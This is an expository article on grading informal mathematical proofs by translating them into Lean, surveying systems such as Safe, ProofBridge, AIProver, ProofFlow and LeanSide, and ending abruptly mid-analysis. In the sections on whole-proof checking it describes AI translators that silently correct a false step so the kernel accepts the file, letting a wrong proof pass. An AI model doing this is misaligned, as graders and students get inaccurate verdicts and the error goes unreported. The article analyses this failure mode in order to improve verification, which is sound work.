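# Checking informal mathematical proofs by translating them into Lean

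## Informal proofs, Lean, and the idea of grading by translation

Grading by translation checks mathematical proofs written by a person or a language model in ordinary prose. A separate model rewrites the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check every inference, and the result of that check is the grade. A proof in prose is called informal, however careful it is, and a proof in a language such as Lean is called formal. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of informal mathematics (definitions, theorem statements or proofs) into a formal language, and the model or agent that does it is called the translator. The method can certify that a theorem is true, but it is a separate and harder question whether it can also certify that a particular written proof of the theorem is right.

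A numerical answer is easy to grade because a script can compare it with a key. Proofs can't be graded this way, because a theorem can have many correct proofs that look nothing alike, and one false step can invalidate an otherwise sound argument. Nor does a correct final answer show that the reasoning behind it is correct. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which models guessed the right answer while giving an incorrect proof, and did so more often as the problems got harder.

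Human readers check proofs slowly and miss errors. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that Kapranov and Voevodsky published in 1989 and that Carlos Simpson refuted only in 1998, and a non-trivial bug that Terence Tao found in his own 2023 paper while formalizing it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, in which no researcher can personally check every result. Models that write proofs faster than anyone can read them worsen this bottleneck.

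The usual alternative is a language-model grader, which reads the informal proof and scores it directly, sometimes with a marking scheme or a reference solution. This costs little to run and works on any prose. But because the grader is also a language model, it can miss a plausible error that the model writing the proof missed. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) contrast a formal checker's plain accept or reject with the vague feedback available in informal reasoning.

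### Lean on a small example

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. An informal proof might run:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n. So a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is even.

Here is a Lean version, adapted from an example in Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

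theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  have h : a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
    rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
  exact ⟨m + n, h⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n to be even if there is some k with n = 2k. Next, the theorem statement introduces two natural numbers a and b, gives the names `ha` and `hb` to the assumptions that they are even, and puts the conclusion after the colon. Everything from `by` onward is the proof. The two `obtain` lines pick out m and n, as "for some whole numbers" does in the prose. The `have` line records the calculation, and `rw` carries it out by substituting for a and b and then applying `Nat.mul_add`, the library's name for the distributive law. The last line gives m + n as the number whose double is a + b.

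Commands such as `obtain` and `rw` are tactics, programs that build parts of a fully explicit proof, which Lean users call a proof term. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects a finished formal proof, then checks that the term proves the theorem as stated. If the prose had concluded that a + b = 2(m × n), and the translator had copied the mistake, no combination of tactics could have produced a proof of that line that the kernel would accept, because the line is false. When a = b = 2, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2.

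This division of labour makes Lean attractive for checking the work of language models. Freer and Subramanian say the official kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, and they classify everything else, including whatever a model writes, as untrusted search. The kernel will reject invalid proof terms no matter how many a model tries.

The kernel does not check whether the definitions are the intended ones. If the first line had defined "even" with `3 * k` instead of `2 * k`, and the proof had made the same change, Lean would have accepted a theorem called `even_add_even` that is about multiples of three. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, warn mathematicians that a Lean certificate shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the statement means what its reader thinks.

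Most translators take basic definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main community library of formal definitions and theorems. Mathlib defines an element a as even if a = r + r for some r, which agrees with the definition above for natural numbers. Freer and Subramanian counted 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in the library as of March 2026. They note that people formalizing research mathematics still routinely have to build missing material before they can even state their target theorem.

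One more feature of Lean matters a great deal to a grader. A writer who has not yet worked out the calculation can put `sorry` in its place:

```lean
  have h : a + b = 2 * (m + n) := sorry
```

Lean accepts a file that contains `sorry` but prints a warning. Authors use `sorry` constantly while drafting, but if it remains in a finished proof, part of the proof is missing. It relies on an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. According to Lean's documentation, this axiom can "be used to prove anything".

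Other axioms are acceptable, including the three standard ones in Lean's logic, and most formal mathematics uses at least some of these. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal. Another, the axiom of choice, supplies an element of any collection known to be non-empty. The third lets a mathematician treat equivalent objects as the same object, as when building the integers out of pairs of natural numbers. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, whether directly or through lemmas. Indirect dependencies matter because, according to Lean's reference manual, the editor marks a theorem as successful even when a lemma it depends on uses `sorry`. A grader therefore has to check the list of axioms as well as whether the kernel accepts the proof.

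### From a written proof to a grade

The translator first writes a formal statement of the theorem and picks the definitions it needs. Many competition problems ask a question, but Lean can only prove propositions. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, dealt with this by appending the answer to the question before translating, so that "how many are left over?" became a claim that three are left over. Some benchmarks supply a formal statement written by people, so a system can skip this step and avoid its risks.

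The next step is to translate the proof. Written proofs leave out steps that a competent reader can fill in, but Lean allows no omissions, so a sentence-by-sentence translation seldom passes the checker. A common solution is to translate the proof into a sketch, which is a chain of intermediate claims in the order of the written argument, each with a hole where its justification should go. In the even-numbers example, the sketch would contain the `have` line followed by `sorry`.

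A prover, which is a model or search program that looks for a formal proof of a given formal statement, then tries to fill the holes. It may be a different system from the translator or the same model in another role. It needs only the claim and the facts already established, so it can justify a step in a way the writer never thought of. This hardly matters for the line about 2(m + n), but it matters a lot when the hole is most of the theorem and the only written justification is "the result now follows easily".

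Once the holes are filled, the kernel checks the whole proof. The system should also inspect the axioms and confirm that the proved theorem is still the original one. Lean's reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones, so it recommends stricter checks for them than for an honest colleague's work.

The last step turns the outcome into a grade. If Lean accepts the translation, the proof usually passes. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause might be a false step in the prose, a clumsy translation, a definition missing from Mathlib, or a prover that ran out of time. The system can then mark the proof wrong, try another translation, or abstain by giving a third verdict of "not determined". The kernel can't help with this choice because it checks only the Lean code, not the prose being graded.

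### Where the idea came from

People translated doubtful proofs into Lean before language models could. Leonardo de Moura introduced the language in 2013. In 2019 the mathematician Peter Scholze wrote down a proof so intricate that he was not certain of it. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London a year later whether the argument could be put into Lean. A team led by Johan Commelin did so. According to a presentation from the Lean (2026) project, the team verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it, without fully understanding it. The kernel therefore accepted a corrected and simplified version of Scholze's text. That was no drawback for Scholze, whose doubt was about the theorem, but someone grading the text would have had to keep track of the corrections.

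Researchers began using language models for this kind of translation in 2022. Wu and colleagues showed Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, a few competition problems alongside their formal versions in Isabelle, an older proof assistant that works on similar principles to Lean. They then asked it to translate new problems. They inspected 150 translations by hand and found that 38 (25.3%) were perfect. Most of the failures came from mismatches between informal and formal concepts. When a problem mentioned a "linear function", for instance, Codex made up an Isabelle term, `linear`, as though the library already contained it.

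That work translated only statements, for use in training. The team had Codex translate 3,908 problems, kept the 3,363 syntactically correct results, and trained a prover on the proofs it could find for them. On the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition-level problems with formal statements, the prover's success rate rose from 29.9% to 35.2%. Judging by the hand-checked sample, many of the translated statements were probably wrong. Such errors are tolerable in training, where a prover can learn from a valid proof of the wrong theorem, but not in grading.

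Jiang and colleagues moved from statements to proofs later that year. In their system, a person or a model drafts an informal proof, Codex turns the draft into an Isabelle sketch, and an automated prover fills the gaps. One of their examples is to prove that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof completes the square, the sketch lists the resulting inequalities in order, and the prover has to justify each small algebraic step. On the miniF2F test problems, the automated prover solved 20.9% alone, 39.3% with sketches from human-written proofs, and 38.9% with sketches from drafts by Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text.

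This system has almost all the parts of a grader, but its purpose was to find formal proofs, and it used informal proofs only to help find them. Jiang and colleagues wrote that a draft "only needs to be *useful*" for producing a good sketch. Minerva wrote 100 drafts for each problem, and the problem counted as solved if any of them led to a formal proof, whereas a grader must judge each draft separately. The system also solved 34.0% of the test problems without an informal proof. A formal proof was therefore weak evidence that the draft behind it was good.

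They briefly tried using the system for grading. They took 50 Minerva drafts that had each led to a successful formal proof, read them by hand, and judged 29 to be entirely correct. They then discarded the problems that the automated prover could solve without any help, reasoning that the draft must have contributed something in the remaining cases. That left 27 drafts, of which 21 were correct. The filter therefore had a precision of 77.8% (the share of passed drafts that were correct) and a recall of 72.4% (the share of correct drafts that passed). The recall figure makes the filter look better than it is, because the sample included only drafts that had made it through translation and so left out any correct drafts that had failed there.

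Translators have improved greatly since. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Weng, Du and colleagues (2025), treats checking model-written output as an emerging use of autoformalization in its own right. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days of largely autonomous work. According to Anthropic's technical account, people wrote none of the Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. However, the theorem was already known to be true, and Claude was not grading someone else's attempt to prove it.

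Grading a proof by translating it into Lean can pass an incorrect proof if the translator or prover changes the theorem or repairs the argument during translation. It can also fail a correct proof if the translator or prover can't put it into a form that the kernel accepts.

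## Systems that translate a written proof and run the checker

Systems that check written mathematics with a proof assistant differ mainly in how much text they translate at once. One might translate only a question and a proposed answer, while another translates a theorem with its whole proof. Translating smaller pieces makes it easier to tell the author where something went wrong. A system that translates larger pieces can check that the parts together prove the theorem, but its translator and prover have more opportunities to depart from the text.

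### Choosing among sampled answers

The first systems of this kind chose between answers and did not grade proofs. A language model that answers the same question several times, with some randomness each time, often gives different answers. Majority voting picks the most common one, which fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. *Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) used translation to remove bad solutions first. A language model translates the question and a batch of sampled solutions into Isabelle, which automatically checks whether the translations are consistent. The system rejects the solutions that fail and uses the rest to choose an answer.

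Zhou and colleagues tested the method on competition problems (the MATH dataset) and on two sets of simpler word problems, GSM8K and MultiArith. It beat majority voting on all three, by more than 12% on GSM8K. The batches contained wrong solutions, but the test measured only whether the system's final answer was right, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning still counted as a success.

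*FANS* (2025) moved answer selection to Lean 4, the current version of the language, by translating each question and candidate answer into a statement to be proved in Lean. A proof of that statement is good evidence for the answer, but it can differ completely from the model's written solution.

### Checking one step at a time

To judge the reasoning, a system has to translate the reasoning. Take the theorem that if n is odd, then n² − 1 is divisible by 8. Here is a three-step proof with a mistake in it:

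> Let n = 2k + 1, where k is an integer.
> (1) Then n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1.
> (2) The product k(k + 1) is divisible by 4.
> (3) So n² − 1 is divisible by 8.

The theorem is true, but step 2 is false because k(k + 1) is 2 when k = 1. The writer needed only the weaker claim that k(k + 1) is divisible by 2, which holds because one of any two consecutive integers is even.

A step-by-step checker turns each step into a separate statement of the form "these premises imply this conclusion". In Lean, with `ℤ` for the integers and `∣` for "divides", the statements might be:

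```lean
theorem step1 (n k : ℤ) (hn : n = 2 * k + 1) :
    n ^ 2 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) + 1 := sorry

theorem step2 (k : ℤ) : 4 ∣ k * (k + 1) := sorry

theorem step3 (n k : ℤ) (h1 : n ^ 2 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) + 1)
    (h2 : 4 ∣ k * (k + 1)) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := sorry
```

A prover then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. It can prove step 1 by expanding the square. It can also prove step 3, which follows from its premises even though one of them is false. It can't prove step 2, but this doesn't show that the step is false, because provers also fail on some true statements. The system can therefore look for a proof of the negation, which says that there is a k for which 4 does not divide k(k + 1). The case k = 1 proves it. Steps 1 and 3 are then marked "proved" and step 2 "refuted", so the writer knows which line to fix.

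This only works if the translator gets the premises right. If it left out n = 2k + 1, step 1 would become false, and the system would report the translator's mistake as an error in the written proof.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, built a step-by-step checker in Lean. Their system takes a question and five sampled solutions, and it outputs the solution with the highest score. It first splits each solution into steps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then tries up to three times to write a Lean statement for each step. If a step rewrites an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one becomes the conclusion. A separate prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement. Each step ends in one of four states:

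- The step needs no checking, for instance because it only repeats or summarizes something.
- GPT-4o could not express the step in Lean.
- The prover proved the statement.
- The prover failed to prove the statement.

The system never tries to prove a negation, so step 2 in the example would end in the same state as a true step that was too hard to prove. Liu and colleagues therefore do not treat an unproved step as wrong. Instead, a very small neural network scores the whole solution between 0 and 1 from its sequence of states. The network learns which sequences tend to accompany correct final answers, and about 2,000 solutions to 500 questions were generally enough to train it. The system combines this score with one from a process reward model, a language model that reads the steps and estimates whether they are leading to the right answer.

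On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among the five solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for each of the four models that wrote the solutions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 49.1 | 26.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
| Majority vote | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
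| Lean states only | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Best process reward model | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Best pair of reward models, no Lean | 59.6 | 35.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| Process reward model and Lean states | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| Perfect choice | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

A network given the Lean states but not the text beat a majority vote for three of the four models, so the states do contain useful information. But combining two ordinary reward models gave much of the same improvement as combining the Lean states with one. Lean added 0.4 to 2.3 points over the best such pair. On GSM8K, the full system beat the best single alternative by 0.2 to 1.0 points. On CollegeMath, a set of college-level problems, it won by 0.4 to 3.0 points for three of the models and lost by 0.5 points for GPT-4o. It needed roughly four to eight times as many language-model queries as a process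 reward model.

Liu and colleagues also collected 30,809 Lean statements from solutions to 500 training problems, and the prover proved 81.2% of them. The rest are false steps, bad translations and true statements that the prover could not prove. As with *Don't Trust*, the sampled solutions included wrong ones, but the main test scored only final answers, so it does not measure how often the system can find the step where a solution went wrong.

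Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, made translation easier by not using a proof assistant. Their system, MATH-VF, translates a solution into SimpleMath, a notation they designed to stay close to ordinary mathematical writing. The translator, DeepSeek-V3, also records which earlier statements each conclusion depends on. Another copy of the same model, the critic, then judges whether each conclusion follows from those statements. A solution passes if every step passes. If a step fails, the critic explains why.

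The critic can use SymPy, which does symbolic algebra, and Z3, which checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. To check a step with Z3, the critic supplies the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If Z3 shows that these can't all hold, the conclusion follows. Recording which premises each conclusion depends on keeps the checks short, because almost no conclusion has more than four. For a solution with 20 statements to check, the critic reads at most about 80 statements in total, compared with 210 if it reread everything up to that point each time.

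Zhou and Zhang report that MATH-VF correctly judged whether a solution contained an error 92.4% to 95.7% of the time, on MATH-500 solutions by four different models. The same model reading the prose directly, without tools, was right 87.9% to 90.6% of the time, and a system that translated into Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, was right only 2.2% to 6.8% of the time. These numbers are hard to interpret. One of the four models got 19.8% of its answers wrong, so a checker that rejected everything should have scored about 20% on that model's solutions, yet the Coq system scored 3.9%. The measure may count a failed translation as a wrong verdict, or it may cover only correct solutions, in which case even a high score is no evidence that the system catches errors.

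ProcessBench, a test set for finding errors in the steps of a solution, gives clearer evidence because it includes flawed solutions. MATH-VF had an average F1 score of 74.1, compared with 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large process reward model. The F1 score is high only if a system does well on both flawed and correct solutions. MATH-VF scored higher on only one of the four parts, the olympiad problems, by 76.1 to 74.3. When used to choose among eight solutions, it beat majority voting by 0.5 to 5.0 points for three of the four models and lost by 0.7 points for the other. Sending the critic's explanations back to the model that wrote the solution raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.6 points more than having that model criticize its own work.

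An example in the paper's appendix illustrates the risk of leaving the final decision to a model. The critic has to check whether f(x) < 0 implies x² < y, where

f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1.

As printed, the algebra tool's factorization is (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1). Z3 correctly confirms that x² − y + 1 < 0 implies x² < y, and the critic accepts the step. But the factorization has a sign error, since the last factor should be x² − y − 1. The step is false, because when x = y = 0, f(x) is −2 but x² is not less than y. The error may be a misprint, but if the system made it, nothing in the design would have caught it. Lean's kernel would have rejected the factorization.

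### Translating the whole proof

A whole-proof system writes a single Lean file containing both the theorem and its proof, and it passes the proof if the file passes the kernel and axiom checks. First attempts usually fail, often for dull reasons such as a misremembered name from Mathlib, so most systems use a compile-and-repair loop:

1. The translator reads the informal theorem and proof and writes a Lean file.
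2. Lean tries to compile the file. If it fails, it reports what went wrong and on which line.
3. The translator gets its own file back along with the error message, and writes a new version.
4. The loop stops when Lean accepts a version or when the system reaches a limit on attempts.

Suppose that the translator renders the flawed proof about odd numbers faithfully the first time. Lean will report an error at the line claiming that 4 divides k(k + 1). The loop treats this as a problem with the Lean file, just as it would treat a misspelled name, and an obliging translator can fix it by changing the 4 to a 2:

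```lean
theorem odd_sq (n k : ℤ) (hn : n = 2 * k + 1) :
    8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  have h1 : n ^ 2 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) + 1 := by
    rw [hn]; ring
  have h2 : 2 ∣ k * (k + 1) :=
    (Int.even_mul_succ_self k).two_dvd
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h2
  exact ⟨m, by rw [h1, hm]; ring⟩
```

The kernel correctly accepts this file, because the theorem is true and the new proof is valid. But the written proof was wrong. The translator has made a silent correction, replacing an invalid step with a valid one so that the error no longer appears. The first error message pointed to the right line, but the loop used it only to make the repair. If the translator had instead proved the theorem by checking every possible remainder of n on division by 8, no line of the Lean file would have corresponded to step 2.

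Whole-proof checking does have an advantage when every step is true but the proof stops short. Suppose the writer had gone from step 1 straight to "so n² − 1 is divisible by 4" and ended there. A step-by-step checker could prove both steps and miss that the proof is unfinished. A whole-proof checker still has to prove divisibility by 8, so it can report the gap at the end of the file unless the prover fills it.

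ProofBridge, built by Jana and colleagues, gives the translator relevant examples before the loop begins. It converts each informal proof and each Lean proof into a list of 512 numbers, and is trained to give an informal proof and its Lean counterpart similar lists and unrelated proofs different ones. For each new informal proof, the system finds the five Lean proofs with the closest lists and adds them to the translator's prompt. In a test on 3,895 pairs, the correct Lean counterpart ranked first for 52.8% of the informal proofs, up from 16.1% for the ordinary text-matching model the team started from.

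ProofBridge's translator is a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The loop allows up to five repairs and ends early only if Lean accepts the file and a language model judges that the formal theorem matches the informal one. With 32 attempts at each of 244 miniF2F problems, ProofBridge produced at least one file that Lean accepted for 95.5% of the problems. For 62.7%, it produced an accepted file whose theorem was also provably equivalent to a reference translation. With a single attempt, the figures were 32.8% and 16.4%.

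The difference between the two measures matters for grading, and they can move in opposite directions. When Jana and colleagues gave the unmodified base model five random examples, the share of problems with an accepted file rose from 75.0% to 93.9%, while the share that also had an equivalent theorem fell from 40.2% to 31.6%. The examples helped the model write Lean that compiled, but the Lean more often stated a theorem that was not equivalent to the original. Neither measure compares the formal proof with the informal proof, and the test set contained no deliberately wrong proofs.

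*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) targets longer, research-level proofs and lists four properties a good translation should have. Lean can certify that the file is type-correct (it compiles) and complete (nothing is left unproved). The other two properties require a judge because they compare the Lean with the prose. Statement faithfulness requires the formal statement and its definitions to match the meaning of the informal theorem. Proof faithfulness requires the formal proof to follow the reasoning of the written proof, including its errors and gaps if the translation is used for grading.

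AIProver is an agent built on an open-weight language model with 119 billion parameters. Over many turns, the model can search Mathlib, edit a Lean file, compile it, and decide what to do next. A program called a harness runs these actions, controls what the model sees, and determines when it stops. The developers alternated between training the model and having a coding agent rewrite the harness. The coding agent could see every earlier version of the harness, including the failures, and the errors each had made.

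The training reward favors stating the right theorem over finishing a proof. A file that does not compile earns 0.05 out of 1. A file that compiles and states the right theorem but has an incomplete proof earns 0.50, more than the 0.30 for a complete proof of an unrelated theorem. A complete proof of the right theorem earns at least 0.90, and the last 0.10 depends on how close its length is to that of a reference proof. Length counts partly because very short Lean proofs often rely on a powerful automatic tactic.

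The team tested the system on 771 theorems with proofs for which they knew of no public Lean version. 700 came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 71 from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. An attempt succeeded if it produced a complete Lean file that Lean accepted and two language-model judges agreed that the theorem was the right one, and each theorem was allowed four attempts. AIProver by itself succeeded on 36.7% of the theorems, up from 15.7% for the original model in the original harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded on 41.9% alone, 54.3% with OpenGauss, an open-source harness from Math Inc., and 79.8% with AIProver as a helper. Claude Code with AIProver cost $1.55 per attempt.

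These results concern only the theorem, not its proof. Jana, Hoang and colleagues define proof faithfulness but do not score it, because they know of no reliable way to. They note that language-model judges are far less reliable on proofs than on theorems. They cite two attempts that still rely on such judges, ProofFlow (discussed below) and *FaithformBench* (2026), which tests whether translators repair flawed steps. An AI agent wrote the prose for the 700 Mizar proofs in their test by translating the formal originals. All the test proofs were meant to be correct, so the test shows how well AIProver can formalize good proofs but not whether it can recognize bad ones.

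### Preserving the structure of the argument

*PROOFFLOW* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that uses a graph of the proof to restrict which facts the prover may use at each step. First, a language model divides the theorem and proof into conditions, definitions, intermediate claims and conclusions, and draws an arrow from each item to the items that depend on it. A program checks that there are no circular dependencies and that every item except the conclusions has another item that depends on it. Next, a translator turns each item into Lean, writing each claim as a separate lemma whose premises are only the items that point to it. A prover then tries to prove the lemmas. The translator and the prover can each retry up to five times in response to errors Lean reports.

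One of the team's examples is a correct proof of nearly the same theorem about odd numbers. The writer expands n² as 4k² + 4k + 1, factors this as 4k(k + 1) + 1, and continues from the factored form. When the researchers let the prover use every earlier fact, it proved the factored form but derived the next step from the expansion instead. Every line was valid, but nothing depended on the factoring step. This can easily happen in an ordinary Lean proof, because each `have` line can use everything that came before it. When the graph was enforced, the prover had to use the factored form.

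Cabral and colleagues also propose a measure of how well a translation preserves a proof, which they call ProofScore. For a proof with n steps, it is

ProofScore = (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ cᵢ dᵢ.

Here fᵢ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the Lean statement of step i matches the prose. The value cᵢ is 1 if the Lean for that step compiles and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is 1 if the step depends on the right earlier steps and 0 otherwise. Because the score multiplies the three values, a step with a zero in any of them contributes nothing. If a three-step translation has one perfect step, one that does not compile, and one that compiles but relies on the wrong earlier step, it scores 1/3.

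On 184 undergraduate-level proofs, ProofFlow scored 0.545, a method that translated the entire proof at once scored 0.123, and one that wrote the Lean proof step by step scored 0.072. The size of this gap is misleading, because a single error gives an all-at-once translation a score of zero, while ProofFlow gets credit for each good step. ProofFlow also used models specialized for Lean, while the other two methods used a general-purpose model. If only complete proofs count, every step passed Lean's check for 37.5% of the proofs with ProofFlow, 14.1% with the all-at-once method, and 0.5% with the step-by-step method.

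The fairest comparison is between ProofFlow and the version without the graph restriction, which used the same models. That version scored 0.417, and Lean accepted every step in 35.3% of its proofs. The graph therefore had little effect on how many proofs compiled, but a larger effect on how closely they followed the original. This comparison still favours ProofFlow somewhat, because enforcing the graph automatically makes dᵢ equal to 1, so the score would not reflect errors in the graph the language model drew.

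ProofFlow also has a rule for identifying the cause when a step fails. If the language model rates the match between the prose and the Lean below 0.6, ProofFlow attributes the failure to the translator. Otherwise, the prover tries to prove the statement, and if it fails, the system looks for a proof of the negation. If the system finds one, it reports a problem in the original proof. If not, it attributes the failure to the prover. For step 2 of the flawed proof about odd numbers, the rule would give the right result as long as the translator kept the 4.

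In the main experiment, 53.3% of the 1,737 steps went through without a problem. The system blamed the translator for 38.9%, the prover for 5.6%, and the original proof for 2.2%. The researchers had not planted any errors, but some of the flagged problems were genuine. In one proof, the author had written

3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ = (a² − b²)(a − b),

where the left side is three times the right. Another proof used the angle of a complex number z without saying that z was not zero. Other flags are less convincing. One proof said "we get" an equation that was true only when r = 1, and the system objected because the equation does not hold for every r. The researchers call this an ambiguity in the prose, but the author may simply have meant the equation as a condition to solve. Because they didn't test the system on a set of known errors, there is no way to tell how many it missed.

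### Returning comments to the writer

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, combined step-by-step and whole-proof checking in a tool for undergraduates who know no Lean. A student types a proof or uploads a photograph of a handwritten one, and the tool returns comments in ordinary English. It has four main parts:

- A pre-processor works out what ambiguous phrases refer to and divides the text into small units. It labels each unit as an assertion, which claims something new, or a declaration, which does something like introducing a variable or repeating a known fact.
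- A scaffolder turns each assertion into a Lean lemma, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
- A prover tries to prove each lemma. If it succeeds with all of them, an assembler tries to combine them into a proof of the whole theorem.
- An informalizer translates the Lean statements and error messages back into prose. It does not see the student's text, so its account of each step describes what Lean checked, and the student can compare this with what they meant.

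The prover and assembler both use the compile-and-repair loop, but the loop can change only a lemma's proof. The scaffolder sets the lemma's statement beforehand, which makes it harder for the prover to replace a false claim with a true one. But the scaffolder's Lean also has to compile, and its attempts to fix errors were the main source of silent corrections.

Lean can't check whether a student has shown enough work, since a capable prover may fill in whatever the student left out. Guo and colleagues address this with a library of small Lean lemmas, some of which correspond to items in the course's marking scheme. If the prover needs more than one of these marking-scheme lemmas to justify a single step, the tool warns the student about a large jump. If the assembled proof needs more than two, the tool treats the student's proof as incomplete and suggests what to do next. The library also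 makes the tool faster, because the prover can use its lemmas instead of working out every detail.

The team used LeanSide in a linear algebra course for 13 weeks, with 14 questions. They also observed students using it in two-hour sessions, 23 of which they could analyse. The students, who could look things up but not use AI tools, submitted 137 proofs in total. Experts in the course material judged that 56 were fully correct, 57 had at least one wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. LeanSide is the only Lean-based system in this section whose designers tested it on a substantial number of wrong proofs whose steps experts had judged.

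The tool rarely passed flawed or incomplete proofs, but it also failed about a quarter of the 56 correct ones, reporting an error in 11 and calling another 4 incomplete. Most of its verdicts on individual steps were right, and it rejected only 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully. But a proof has many steps, and one false alarm is enough to fail the whole proof. Many of the false alarms occurred in proofs that took unusual approaches, because the lemma library covered only the solutions that the team had expected.

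The experts found one case in which LeanSide translated a wrong step faithfully but still passed it. The pre-processor had labelled the step as a repetition of a known fact, and LeanSide does not check those. The figure leaves out the wrong steps whose meaning changed in translation, which made up nearly a fifth of the total. *Safe* has a similar weak point in its "needs no checking" state, because a language model decides which steps Lean does not check.

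The system was better at finding wrong steps than at explaining what was wrong with them. The experts judged that 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps described the actual mistake. Most of the poor messages reported that Lean could not resolve a small technical point within a step that the student regarded as obvious. When the assembler could not complete a proof, only 3 of its 13 messages were helpful, compared with 11 of 13 hints based on the marking scheme. Students revised and resubmitted their work 87 times during the sessions, and 52 of these revisions led to progress.

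## What acceptance and rejection tell the grader

When Lean accepts a translation, the grader would like to conclude that the written proof is correct. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The check was sound. The Lean file compiles, contains no unproved parts or added assumptions, and does not exploit a bug in the kernel.
2. The formal statement is faithful to the informal theorem.
3. The formal proof is faithful to the written proof, mistakes included.

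A sound check and a faithful statement are enough to show that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is correct, because a true theorem can have incorrect proofs. The repaired Lean file about odd numbers met both conditions, but the written proof it was translated from was still wrong.

Most people who use Lean need to know only that a formal proof exists. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that for verified software, once the statement is correct, the contents of the proof are in theory irrelevant and "only its existence matters". Liehr and colleagues tell mathematicians much the same about one-off verifications of their own papers, where the code's only purpose is to compile the theorem. A grader, unlike these users, has to judge the informal proof itself.

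In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn against confusing translating a text so that its meaning survives with finding some Lean proof of its theorem, which is much easier. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but it does not establish how often a translator goes wrong on ordinary proofs, which is what a grader needs to know.

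### What a rejection means

A grader who concludes that a proof is wrong because Lean accepted no translation of it is assuming that, if the proof were correct, the translator would almost certainly have produced a file that Lean accepts. The reliability of Lean's kernel doesn't justify this assumption, because a translation can also fail for reasons unrelated to the written proof.

A refutation is much stronger evidence of an error than a failure to find a proof. If the prover proves the negation of a faithfully stated theorem, the theorem is false and every proof of it is wrong, so the grader can reject the proof without reading it. Refuting a single step also exposes an error, as long as the translator rendered the step and its premises faithfully.

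A rejection without a refutation is more reliable if the translator rarely fails on correct proofs, and an acceptance is more reliable if the translator rarely passes wrong ones.

### Why a stronger translator can be a worse grader

In this invented example, a grader receives 1,000 written proofs of true theorems, 600 correct and 400 wrong. Every check is sound and every formal statement is faithful. One translator stays fairly close to the text, and Lean accepts its translations of 80% of the correct proofs and 15% of the wrong ones. Another has a much more powerful prover, and Lean accepts its translations of 98% of the correct proofs and 60% of the wrong ones.

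| | Weaker translator | Stronger translator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted, out of 600 | 480 | 588 |
| Wrong proofs accepted, out of 400 | 60 | 240 |
| All proofs accepted | 540 | 828 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are correct | 89% | 71% |
| All proofs rejected | 460 | 172 |
| Share of rejected proofs that are correct | 26% | 7% |
| Right verdicts, out of 1,000 | 820 | 748 |

The stronger translator's 828 formal proofs are all valid and their theorems are all true, but 240 of the written proofs are wrong. These passed because the translator could prove the theorems without using the broken steps. With this translator, acceptance raises the chance that a written proof is correct from 60% before the Lean check to only 71% after it.

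The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (pass rate for correct proofs ÷ pass rate for wrong proofs).

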